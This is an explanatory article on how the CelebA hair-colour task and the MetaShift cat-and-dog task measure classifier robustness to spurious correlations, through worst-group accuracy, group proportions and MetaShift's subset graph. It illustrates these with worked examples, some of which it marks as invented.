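# Spurious correlations in the CelebA and MetaShift benchmarks, and how their groups are used to measure robustness

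## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the two datasets

Machine-learning researchers test image classifiers on two collections of photographs, CelebA and MetaShift. CelebA contains the faces of celebrities, and the usual task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond. MetaShift contains animals and everyday objects in different surroundings, and the usual task is to tell cats from dogs. In both tasks, the correct answer is correlated in the training images with a feature that does not define it. Few of the blond people are men, and most of the cats are indoors. A classifier that relies on this correlation can score well overall and still fail on blond men or outdoor cats. To detect such failures, researchers sort the test images into groups and report the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

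An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a company wants one to sort pet pictures in a phone's photo album. It collects a few thousand photographs, and people give each one its correct label $y$, cat or dog. Owners mostly photograph cats on the sofa and dogs in the park. The setting, indoor or outdoor, is then an attribute $a$, which is a recorded property, other than the label, that correlates with the label in training.

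Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its predictions fit the labels. The ordinary procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a prediction fits the label. The loss that ultimately matters is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the 0-1 loss is hard to optimise because it jumps between its two values. Training therefore uses a smoother substitute, such as the cross-entropy loss.

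The formula does not distinguish the shape of a cat's ears from the sofa underneath it. If the sofa helps lower the average loss, ERM will tend to produce a network that uses it. The link between cats and indoor scenes is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but does not define the label and may fail elsewhere. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from text. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" often appear when the sentences contradict each other, so a model can learn to look for those words and ignore the meaning. Gender or race can also be spuriously correlated with the label, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out, and the model's errors then fall on particular people.

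### Four groups and two accuracies

A group is the set of all examples that share the same attribute $a$ and label $y$. Two attribute values and two labels make four groups: indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority groups, which are rare in training because they go against the correlation.

Take a test set of $n$ examples, $n_g$ of them in group $g$, and write $\hat y_i$ for the classifier's answer on example $i$. The accuracy on one group is

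$$\text{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i = y_i\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

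Some invented figures for the pet classifier show how far apart the two can lie.

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor cats | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Outdoor cats | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Indoor dogs | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Outdoor dogs | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 927 | 92.7% |

Average accuracy is 92.7% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. The classifier does worse than chance on outdoor cats because the background is associated with the wrong label. This barely affects the average because the two minority groups make up only a tenth of the images. If the classifier got all of those images wrong, its average accuracy would still be 88.2%.

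Papers in this field usually report both numbers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy as its primary metric and gives average accuracy beside it. A third measure weights every group equally, regardless of size, and comes to 71.5% in the table. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) calls this the "mean", while *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls accuracy on a group-balanced dataset "adjusted accuracy". Neither is the plain average, so readers comparing papers have to check which measure a column contains.

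### Why the worst group stands for every reweighting

The share of each group in the test data need not match its share in training. To express this, let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group $g$. Yang and colleagues write the training and test data as two mixtures of the same groups:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are never negative, and each set sums to 1. Suppose the company's training photographs have the same proportions as the table, with 45% indoor cats, 5% outdoor cats, 5% indoor dogs and 45% outdoor dogs. The app's customers, however, mostly have outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so the shares become 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, in the same order. If the accuracy on each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 92.7% to 55.6%.

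The company did not know the new weights beforehand, but it could have asked how high the expected loss would be under the least favourable weights. Let $R_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$.

1. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted sum $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(\theta)$, which is linear in the weights.
2. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, since $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(\theta) \le \max_g R_g(\theta) \sum_g \beta_g = \max_g R_g(\theta)$. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss reaches this bound.

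Hence

$$\max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g(\theta) = \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

The possible weightings of four groups form a tetrahedron. Each corner represents a test population made up of one group, and a linear function on a tetrahedron has its maximum at a corner. Sagawa and colleagues use this equality to define group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With the 0-1 loss, which is the relevant one for measurement, $R_g$ is the error rate on group $g$, so the lowest accuracy that any mixture can produce is the worst-group accuracy. The pet classifier's expected accuracy will not drop below 40%, however the company's customers mix the four groups, provided that the 50 test images of outdoor cats gave a fair estimate.

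The guarantee depends on an assumption that Hu and colleagues state explicitly, that the proportions of the groups change but the distribution of data within each group, $P_g$, does not. Suppose the outdoor cats in the test set were photographed on summer lawns, and new customers photograph theirs in snow. These are still outdoor cats, but $P_g$ has changed, so the 40% floor no longer applies. The same happens if the shares of an unrecorded attribute change within a group. Hu and colleagues' method requires the user to supply the groups, based on knowledge of how the data are likely to shift.

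Robustness can also be defined without groups, as a classifier's error under the worst reweighting of single images within some statistical distance of the training data. Hu and colleagues proved that, for classification, this worst-case error ranks classifiers exactly as ordinary average error does, as long as it stays below 100%. The worst reweighting puts the extra weight on whichever images the classifier gets wrong, so the worst-case error depends only on how large a share of the data those images make up. Forcing all the images in a group to share one weight removes this problem, but the result is then only as good as the choice of groups.

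Worst-group accuracy is also a pessimistic number, because it allows the mix to move any distance, even to a population of nothing but outdoor cats. Hu and colleagues' own measure limits the move to a size $\delta$. For one common way of measuring that size, and for moves that are not too large, the worst-case error works out as

$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g \alpha_g \bigl(R_g(\theta) - R(\theta)\bigr)^2},$$

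where $R(\theta)$ is the ordinary error. The second term grows with the spread between the groups. With $\delta = 0.5$, the value in their experiments, the pet classifier's worst-case accuracy would be about 81%, roughly double the worst-group figure. The formula also takes all four groups into account. Worst-group accuracy depends on one: if the company raised its accuracy on indoor dogs from 50% to 90%, the score would remain at 40%.

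### Subpopulation shift and domain generalisation

In a subpopulation shift, the groups in the test data all occur in training, but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the test data come from contexts that did not occur in training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. They write that researchers typically try to minimise the largest error over the test domains under subpopulation shift, and the average error on the new domains in domain generalisation. Their examples of domain generalisation include a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and used at another, and an animal classifier used with camera traps in new places.

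The corner argument does not apply in these cases. A new hospital that stains slides in its own way is not a mixture of the training hospitals, so a model's accuracy there can fall below its lowest accuracy among them.

The two problems can overlap. A test domain may be present in training but extremely rare, and one of the WILDS datasets combines both problems, with satellite images from the same regions in training and test but from later years in the test. Researchers also define the terms differently. Yang and colleagues count attributes that are missing from training as one type of subpopulation shift, which they call "attribute generalization", while Koh and colleagues would call this domain generalisation. The hair-colour task and the indoor/outdoor version of the cat and dog task are subpopulation shifts on either definition, since all four groups occur in training. *Generative Classifiers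 Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) likewise uses CelebA as its example of subpopulation shift and the hospital slides as its example of domain generalisation.

### CelebA, MetaShift and Waterbirds

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* to train and evaluate a system that recognises facial attributes. It has about 200,000 images of ten thousand people, and a professional labelling company annotated each image with forty attributes, among them blond hair, eyeglasses, smiling and male. Liu and colleagues reported one accuracy per attribute, 95% for blond hair, with no breakdown by any other attribute. Five years later Sagawa and colleagues turned CelebA into a test of robustness by using blond hair as the label and the annotated gender as the spurious attribute. These two attributes divide the images into four groups, and the smallest,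 blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still lists the task among four widely used benchmarks for spurious correlation.

Liang and Zou (2022), by contrast, built *MetaShift* to study distribution shift. They took photographs from Visual Genome, where annotators had already tagged the objects, and sorted each class by context, producing 12,868 sets of images across 410 classes. One set might contain cats with a sink, for example. Researchers can combine the sets freely, so they can train and test on different contexts or on the same contexts in different proportions. Most later work on spurious correlations uses only the cat and dog task, in which the large groups are indoor cats and outdoor dogs. This task is much smaller than CelebA. Its version in SubpopBench, the suite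 in which Yang and colleagues compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets, has 2,276 training images.

A third dataset, Waterbirds, often appears alongside these two. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Because they controlled the pasting, they could split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. They couldn't balance CelebA this way because they had no way to generate more images of its rare groups.

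That freedom affects average accuracy. *SAGE* (2026), which evaluates on all three datasets, lists 642 test images each for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, although the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water. A plain average over such a test set would give the rare groups far more weight than they had in training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data when they report an average for Waterbirds. With this weighting, a network trained with ERM reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Liang and Zou also used a balanced test set for their cat and dog task, but reported average accuracy without reweighting. A classifier that did badly on the minority groups would get a lower average under their method than under Sagawa and colleagues', but the same worst-group accuracy.

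## How the CelebA hair-colour task is built

Sagawa and colleagues could not rebalance CelebA, so the hair-colour task keeps the proportions of the original collection of celebrity photographs. Liu and colleagues built CelebA from CelebFaces, an existing set of celebrity faces. Their Hong Kong laboratory's download page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about twenty per person, all from the internet. Each image has forty yes-or-no annotations, for a total of more than eight million. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adult participants.

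Liu and colleagues divided the images by person. The first 8,000 people went into the training set (162,770 images), the next 1,000 into what is now the validation set (19,867 images), and the last 1,000 into the test set (19,962 images). No celebrity appears in more than one set, so a network cannot do well on the test set by remembering a face together with its hair colour.

Sagawa and colleagues kept this official split. Their label $y$ is CelebA's Blond_Hair attribute, and their spurious attribute $a$ is Male. "Women" and "men" below refer to the annotators' answers for Male, which are open to objections of their own.

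### The non-blond class

Sagawa and colleagues call their two classes "blond" and "dark". *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) calls the second class "no_blond_hair", which is more accurate. CelebA has no single field for hair colour. It has separate yes-or-no attributes for black, blond, brown and grey hair, and for baldness and wearing a hat. Sagawa and colleagues' four training groups add up to 162,770 images, the whole training set, so every image not marked as blond is in the "dark" class. That class therefore includes people with grey hair, bald people, and people whose hair is hidden under a hat, unless an annotator marked them as blond.

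Many CelebA faces may have no clear hair colour. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023), a paper on extracting personal traits from face-recognition models, used 155,304 CelebA images for its models of gender and eyeglasses but only 93,942 for its model of four hair colours, most likely because many faces are labelled with none of the four colours or with more than one. The blond task puts faces with black hair, a shaved head or a baseball cap in the same non-blond class.

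### The four training groups

*ExMap* (2024), which proposes a method for finding groups without annotations, lists the size of every group in each part of the data. The training counts are:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Among the women, 24% are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Men make up 6% of the blond class and 48% of the non-blond class, so gender is heavily skewed among blond people but nearly balanced among everyone else.

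Unlike the pet classifier's training set, CelebA has only one minority group. Non-blond women contradict the rule that women are blond, but they are not a second minority group because they are the largest group in the training set.

### What gender predicts without the hair

A classifier that uses only gender can do no better on the training images than predicting "non-blond" every time, which is correct for 85% of them. This is because most women in the training set are non-blond, as are most men, so "non-blond" is the best guess for both. Predicting "blond" for every woman and "non-blond" for every man would be correct for only 55% of the images (22,880 blond women and 66,874 non-blond men).

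*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) compared several attribute classifiers on CelebA. Because many of the forty attributes are heavily skewed, it included a baseline called "Trivial" that always predicts the more common value of an attribute. For blond hair, this baseline is about 85% accurate, so an average accuracy in the mid-nineties should be compared with that figure.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, compared with 77% for one that always answered "landbird". A network can therefore come close to a perfect training score without using the bird itself. On CelebA, a network cannot exceed 85% unless it uses the hair or something else that correlates with hair colour.

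### Gender as a prior

Gender becomes useful once a classifier combines it with the hair. Let $h$ stand for everything the image shows about the hair, and assume that within each class this evidence is distributed in the same way for women and men. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that a person is blond:

$$\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{non-blond}\mid h,a)} = \frac{P(h\mid \text{blond})}{P(h\mid \text{non-blond})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid a)}{P(\text{non-blond}\mid a)}$$

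The first factor on the right is the strength of the hair evidence. The second is the prior odds, which depend on gender alone and come straight from the table of training counts:

- for a woman, 22,880 / 71,629 = 0.319, or about 1 to 3
- for a man, 1,387 / 66,874 = 0.0207, or about 1 to 48

The odds of being blond are about 15 times higher for a woman than for a man. Suppose a poorly lit photograph shows hair that could be blond or light brown, and that hair of this appearance is ten times as common among blond people as among non-blond people. For a woman, the odds become 10 × 0.319 = 3.19, a probability of 76%. For a man with the same hair, the odds become 0.207, a probability of 17%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger evidence.

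| Hair evidence in favour of blond | Probability for a woman | Probability for a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (hair hidden) | 24% | 2% |
| 3 to 1 | 49% | 6% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 17% |
| 50 to 1 | 94% | 51% |
| 100 to 1 | 97% | 67% |

A classifier that minimises errors on the training population predicts "blond" when the probability exceeds one half. Reaching that threshold takes evidence of a little over 3 to 1 in favour of blond for a woman and 48 to 1 for a man.

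So a classifier can misclassify blond men without having mistaken gender for hair colour. Of a hundred men whose hair gives evidence of 10 to 1 in favour of blond, about 83 are not blond. A classifier that answers "non-blond" for all of them misclassifies the 17 blond men, but no other answer would produce fewer errors under the training distribution. Part of the failure on blond men is therefore correct inference for the training population. It becomes harmful when the population changes, for example to one in which as many men as women are blond, because the prior odds are then wrong.

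The same formula gives a far stronger prior for Waterbirds. Each type of bird is about 19 times as common on its usual background as on the other, so the odds of a waterbird are about 360 times as high over water as over land, compared with the factor of 15 in CelebA. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise predicted that gender would mislead its models less severely than the confounding features in its other datasets.

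The assumption about $h$ is a simplification. Men's and women's hair differs in length and style, so the same shade may be easier to recognise in one group than in the other. This would change the percentages but not the prior odds.

### Two kinds of imbalance in one task

Blond men are rare in CelebA because few people in the dataset are blond (class imbalance) and few of the blond people are men (the spurious correlation). If hair colour and gender were independent, with the same overall shares of blond people and men, the training set would contain about 10,200 blond men. Because of the correlation, it contains 1,387.

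Yang and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting a classifier's prediction into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

Here $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that define the label, in this case the hair. The second factor contains the effect of the attribute, and the third contains the effect of the class shares. Under the same simplifying assumption as before, the prior odds of being blond are the product of these two factors. The class shares alone give odds of 1 to 5.7. The attribute multiplies these odds by 1.8 for a woman and divides them by 8.4 for a man, so a man's prior odds of being blond are 1 to 48.

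A small model illustrates the effect on accuracy. The hair evidence is a single score that follows a bell curve in each class, with equal widths and with centres 2.7 standard deviations apart. This distance is invented, chosen so that the best classifier reaches an average accuracy of about 95%. The three columns give the results for a classifier that uses both gender and the class shares, one that uses only the class shares, and one that uses the hair alone.

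| Group | Hair, class shares and gender | Hair and class shares | Hair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 96% | 98% | 91% |
| Non-blond men | 99.7% | 98% | 91% |
| Blond women | 82% | 76% | 91% |
| Blond men | 47% | 76% | 91% |
| Average on the training mix | 95.3% | 94.5% | 91.1% |

All three classifiers measure hair colour equally well and differ only in how much evidence they require before answering "blond". Taking the class shares into account lowers accuracy on blond men by 15 points, and taking gender into account lowers it by another 29. Using gender raises average accuracy by less than one point, but a training procedure that minimises average error will still use it.

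The first column resembles the result of Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network, which had 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group. This does not prove that the network relied on the odds in this way. It fitted nearly every training image, including those of blond men, so some of its test errors must come from poor generalisation to new faces.

Because the two imbalances act in the same direction, a higher score on blond men could come from correcting either one. A method that uses no gender information can raise worst-group accuracy just by training the network on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, as happened in SubpopBench.

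Yang and colleagues also measured the two imbalances in each of their datasets. Their measures of the correlation between attribute and label included Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. They measured class imbalance as the share of the largest class minus the share of the smallest.

| Dataset | Cramér's V | Gap between class shares |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.31 | 0.70 |
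| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 0.54 |

By these figures, CelebA has the weakest correlation of the three and the most uneven classes, so Yang and colleagues list it under both spurious correlation and class imbalance. They list the cat and dog task under spurious correlation only. But CelebA's low V partly results from its class imbalance. Women are the majority and blond people a small minority, so most women would be non-blond even if every blond person were a woman. In that case, with the training set's class and gender totals unchanged, V would reach its maximum of 0.36, which is close to the actual 0.31.

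### The skew in the test set

The official test set has much the same skew as the training set. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, 0.92% of the validation images and 0.90% of the test images (180 images). Sagawa and colleagues therefore did not have to reweight the average test accuracy to match the training distribution, as they did for Waterbirds. A classifier that always predicts "non-blond" has an average accuracy of 87% on this test set and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

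The training and test sets do not match exactly: 24% of the women are blond in training, compared with 20% in the test set. The images were divided by person, so the twenty or so photographs of one celebrity stay in the same set. *ExMap* suggests that the split was probably random, which would explain the similar shares, but with more than 12,000 test images of women, a random draw of single images would almost never produce a gap of four points. The odds of being blond are about 15 times higher for women than for men in training and about 11 times higher in the test set, so the correlation is somewhat weaker in the test set.

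Grouping by person also limits the variety among the 1,387 training images of blond men. If each man were blond in all of his roughly twenty photographs, the images would show about seventy men. The true number is probably higher, since people dye their hair and annotators judged each image separately.

### Other tasks from the same photographs

Forty attributes allow 1,560 combinations of one label and one spurious attribute, and the code published by Sagawa and colleagues lets users choose a different attribute. In a supplementary experiment, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether group DRO works when the user has specified the groups imperfectly. They replaced Male with Wearing Lipstick and added four attributes with no special relation to hair colour, such as Eyeglasses and Smiling. This produced 64 training groups, but they still measured accuracy on the original four groups.

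Other papers use hair colour as the group instead of the label, or choose a different label. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), which studies how models amplify biases in their training data, groups images by black, blond and brown hair and predicts 23 other attributes, including Male. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), a paper on removing bias from image datasets, uses the attribute Attractive. In the training set, annotators labelled 67.9% of the women's images and 27.9% of the men's as attractive.

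That pair is less strongly correlated than gender and hair colour when measured by odds, since a woman's odds of being marked attractive are only about 5 times a man's. Yet the rule "women are attractive, men are not" agrees with the annotators on about 70% of the training images, while the best constant answer agrees on only 51%. A classifier can partly rely on gender instead of the face because the two classes are nearly equal in size. *Through a fair looking-glass* follows an earlier classification that lists blond hair as a "gender-independent" attribute. This presumably refers to the label's meaning, which is the same for men and women, although blond hair is twelve times as common among the women in CelebA.

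Even papers that use the usual pair of attributes may change the group proportions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* predicts blond hair with gender as the confounding attribute, but discards images until the four groups reach preset sizes. Those sizes determine the prior odds, so the paper's scores are not comparable with results on the official 162,770 training images.

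## How MetaShift turns tagged photographs into subsets

Liang and Zou built MetaShift with a procedure that sorts photographs by 1,853 tags and measures how far apart the resulting sets are, whereas a researcher making a new task from CelebA picks two of its forty attributes by hand. The procedure handles one class of object at a time. For cats, it gathers the cat photographs that carry each tag into a set, links sets that share photographs, and uses those links to calculate distances between the sets. The user then chooses sets for training and testing.

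### The tagged photographs

Liang and Zou used a version of Visual Genome that the GQA project had cleaned. This version has 113,018 images and 1,702 kinds of object. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MetaShift*, more than 33,000 crowd workers contributed to the original annotations.

The card gives the full record of one photograph of a small cat perched on a dock. The record lists thirteen objects: the cat, its head and its tail, two walls, a trailer, a tire, a building, a floor, a walkway, the ground, the dock and some paint. Some objects have attributes, such as "broken" and "wood" for the floor and "black" for the tire. The fields for location and weather are empty.

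MetaShift's tags cover 1,702 objects, 37 general contexts (such as indoor, bedroom, ocean and rainy) and 114 object attributes. Its *Preview* page lists some of the attributes, including materials such as porcelain and brick, and poses such as grazing. An object tag records only that the object is somewhere in the picture. Visual Genome also records that this cat is perched on the dock, but MetaShift treats the dock and the trailer equally as part of the cat's context.

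### One subset for each tag

Write $m_i$ for the list of tags on image $i$. For a class $c$ and a tag $t$, the context subset contains every image of the class that carries the tag:

$$S_{c,t} = \{\, i : i \text{ shows } c \text{ and } t \in m_i \,\}$$

Liang and Zou write these sets as cat(sink) or dog(frisbee), and discard those with fewer than about 25 images. The photograph of the cat on the dock belongs to cat(dock), cat(trailer), cat(ground) and so on, if enough other cat photographs have the same tags. Taken literally, the rule would also produce cat(tail), although a tail is not really a context.

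MetaShift has 12,868 subsets across 410 classes, an average of 31.4 per class, and the average subset has 200.4 images. Pairing every class with each of the 1,853 tags would give about 760,000 subsets, so fewer than 2% of the possible combinations were common enough to keep. The subsets contain about 2.6 million images in total but draw on only 113,018 photographs, so each photograph appears in about 23 subsets on average. For example, a picture of a cat on a sofa can count among both the cats and the sofas.

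The number of subsets depends on the cut-offs. MetaShift's *Getting Started* page describes a released file with 17,938 candidate subsets, of which 13,543 have more than 25 valid images. That is about 700 more than the paper reports. A loading script from Hugging Face (2022), adapted from Liang and Zou's code, also drops every class with five or fewer remaining subsets, which may explain part of the difference. Users can change both cut-offs, so two studies that use "all of MetaShift" may not have the same data.

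An image can belong to many subsets, but worst-group accuracy requires each image to belong to exactly one group. To turn subsets into groups, a user has to choose contexts that exclude each other, such as indoor and outdoor, or decide where to put images that carry both tags. Images with neither tag would be left out, including the photograph of the cat on the dock, which has no recorded location.

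### Linking subsets that share images

Many subsets are nearly the same set under two names, since most photographs of a faucet also show a sink. Liang and Zou therefore draw a graph for each class, the meta-graph, in which every subset is a node. The weight of the edge between two subsets $X$ and $Y$ is their overlap coefficient:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

Suppose 120 cat photographs show a sink, 80 show a faucet and 60 show both. The overlap is the number showing both divided by the size of the smaller subset, or 60/80 = 0.75. A rare context that appears only alongside a common one therefore counts as fully overlapping. If all 30 photographs of cats with a toothbrush also showed a sink, the overlap would be 1, although only a quarter of the sink photographs would show a toothbrush.

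Liang and Zou thin out the graph by removing edges with a weight below about 0.1. Cat(faucet) and cat(sink) would thus need to share at least 8 photographs to stay connected.

The coefficient does not correct for chance. If two tags occur independently among the $N$ images of a class, their subsets share $|X||Y|/N$ images on average, so the expected coefficient is the size of the larger subset divided by $N$. For example, if 400 of 1,000 cat photographs show a wall, Cat(wall) has an expected overlap of 0.4 with every smaller subset, even if the two tags are unrelated. Any tag on more than a tenth of a class's images will therefore tend to be connected to most of the graph, which draws unrelated subsets closer together.

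### From overlap to distance

Overlap alone is a poor measure of similarity because it counts only the images two subsets share. Few photographs show a cat with both a sofa and a bed, so cat(sofa) and cat(bed) may overlap little, even though both may overlap strongly with cat(pillow) and cat(blanket). Liang and Zou account for these common neighbours with spectral embedding, which positions subsets in space so that strongly connected ones are close together.

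Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight of the edge between subsets $i$ and $j$, or 0 if they have no edge. Let $X_i$ now be the position of subset $i$, a list of $K$ coordinates, and stack the positions into a matrix $X$. Liang and Zou choose the positions that solve

$$\min_{X}\ \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert X_i - X_j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X^\top \mathbf{1} = 0,\quad X^\top X = I_K$$

The edges act like springs, with the overlap as their stiffness, and the sum measures how far the springs are stretched in total. Without constraints, they would pull all the subsets to a single point, where the sum is zero. The first constraint centres the positions on the origin. The second gives every coordinate the same fixed spread and prevents two coordinates from repeating the same information.

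The solution comes from the graph's Laplacian, the matrix $L = D - A$, where $D$ has each node's total edge weight on its diagonal. An eigenvector $v$ of $L$ assigns one number to each node. If $v$ has length 1, its eigenvalue equals the total stretch, $\sum A_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$, with each edge counted once. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector gives every node the same number, so it cannot distinguish them. The next eigenvector has the least stretch among unit-length vectors whose numbers add up to zero. Its numbers change little across strong edges and more across weak ones, so it tends to divide the graph where the connections are weakest. Each later eigenvector has the least stretch among unit-length vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The eigenvectors for $\lambda_2, \dots, \lambda_{K+1}$ provide the $K$ coordinates.

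An invented graph with four subsets shows the result. Cat(faucet) and cat(sink) have an overlap of 0.75, and so do cat(plant) and cat(fence). The only other edge, with a weight of 0.15, joins sink to plant, since some kitchens have a plant on the windowsill. With one coordinate, the positions are:

| Subset | Position |
|---|---|
| Cat(faucet) | −0.55 |
| Cat(sink) | −0.45 |
| Cat(plant) | 0.45 |
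| Cat(fence) | 0.55 |

The distance between two subsets is the ordinary straight-line distance between their positions:

$$d(i,j) = \lVert X_i - X_j \rVert$$

Faucet is 0.10 from sink and 1.09 from fence. It shares no images with plant or fence but is somewhat closer to plant, which is connected to sink.

In this small graph, a second coordinate would put faucet farther from sink (1.00) than plant is from sink (0.90). With three coordinates, every pair would be exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the distances would contain no information. The number of coordinates, $K$, therefore has to be much smaller than the number of subsets.

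The same algebra limits the distance $d$ between two subsets to at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, under the stated constraints. Liang and Zou report distances of up to 1.52, so their software must have applied a scaling to the positions that the formula omits. This scaling does not necessarily change which subsets are nearer, but it means that $d$ has no natural unit.

### Merging similar subsets and drawing the data

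A test on cats with faucets would be too easy for a classifier trained on cats with sinks. To make their tests harder, Liang and Zou first merged similar subsets with the Louvain algorithm, which finds communities, or clusters of nodes that are more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the graph. It tries to maximise modularity, the amount by which the edge weight inside communities exceeds what one would expect if the edges were placed at random. An exact solution would take too long on large graphs, so the algorithm proceeds greedily:

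1. Each subset starts as its own community.
2. The algorithm moves single subsets into other communities as long as a move raises the modularity.
3. It shrinks each community to one node, keeps the edge weights between communities, and repeats the process until nothing improves.

In the four-subset example, the best division groups faucet with sink and plant with fence. Edges within these two communities hold 91% of the total edge weight, compared with an expected 50%.

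A merged subset gets the average position of its members, weighted by their sizes, so its distance from another subset can differ greatly from its members' distances. For example, equal numbers of faucet and fence photographs would have an average position of 0, which is 0.45 from sink, although half of the photographs come from a subset only 0.10 away.

The user can then draw training and test sets for either kind of shift. For domain generalisation, the user keeps the test subset fixed and adjusts the size of the shift by choosing training subsets that are nearer to it or farther from it. For subpopulation shift, as in the indoor/outdoor task with cats and dogs, the user changes the proportions of the subsets and does not use the distance $d$.

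Different subsets can still contain the same photograph. A photograph of a dog catching a frisbee on a lawn is in both dog(frisbee) and dog(grass), so a classifier trained on one subset and tested on the other would be tested on some of its training images. Liang and Zou therefore remove every test image from the training set. In the sink and faucet example, testing on all 80 faucet photographs would mean removing 60 of the 120 sink photographs from training.

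The loss of images can be much larger. *$A^2$* (2026), a paper on how vision models locate objects, used MetaShift to build a test with eight kinds of animal. For each animal, it divided the context tags equally between training and test, so that elephants appear with people, ropes and trees in training but with water, umbrellas and dirt in the test. After shared images were removed, the training set had 3,690 entries and the test set 10,829. Zebras had only 57 training entries and 2,230 test entries, so a drop in accuracy on zebras could come from the shortage of training images as well as from the new contexts. The 10,829 test entries include only 6,043 different photographs, because a photograph with several of the test tags appears several times, and it counts towards the score each time.

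### COCO and ImageNet

The procedure works on any collection whose images have several tags. Liang and Zou also applied it to COCO, a set of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object, and produced 80 meta-graphs and 1,321 subsets. The median subset has 124 images, but a few very large subsets raise the mean to 389.

For one version of the cat and dog task, MetaShift builds indoor and outdoor contexts from COCO's broader object categories. Kitchen objects, electronics, appliances, furniture and COCO's own "indoor" category indicate an indoor scene. Vehicles, sports equipment and COCO's "outdoor" category indicate an outdoor one. Because this rule classifies photographs by the objects in them, a cat beside a bicycle in a hallway would count as outdoor.

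A later version, which Liang and Zou presented at a workshop, matches MetaShift's classes to those of ImageNet, the dataset on which many image classifiers are trained. It covers 867 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with an average of 19.3 subsets per class. Researchers can use it to test existing ImageNet classifiers in different contexts without training new ones.

### What the tags and distances assume

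Earlier datasets offered fewer shifts and less control over them. NICO, which gathered its images through web searches for objects in particular contexts, has 190 sets in 19 classes. No one has itemized how the hospital slides in WILDS differ. A MetaShift user who trains on dog(bench) and tests on dog(shelf) can say what changed and can choose a training set closer to or farther from the test set.

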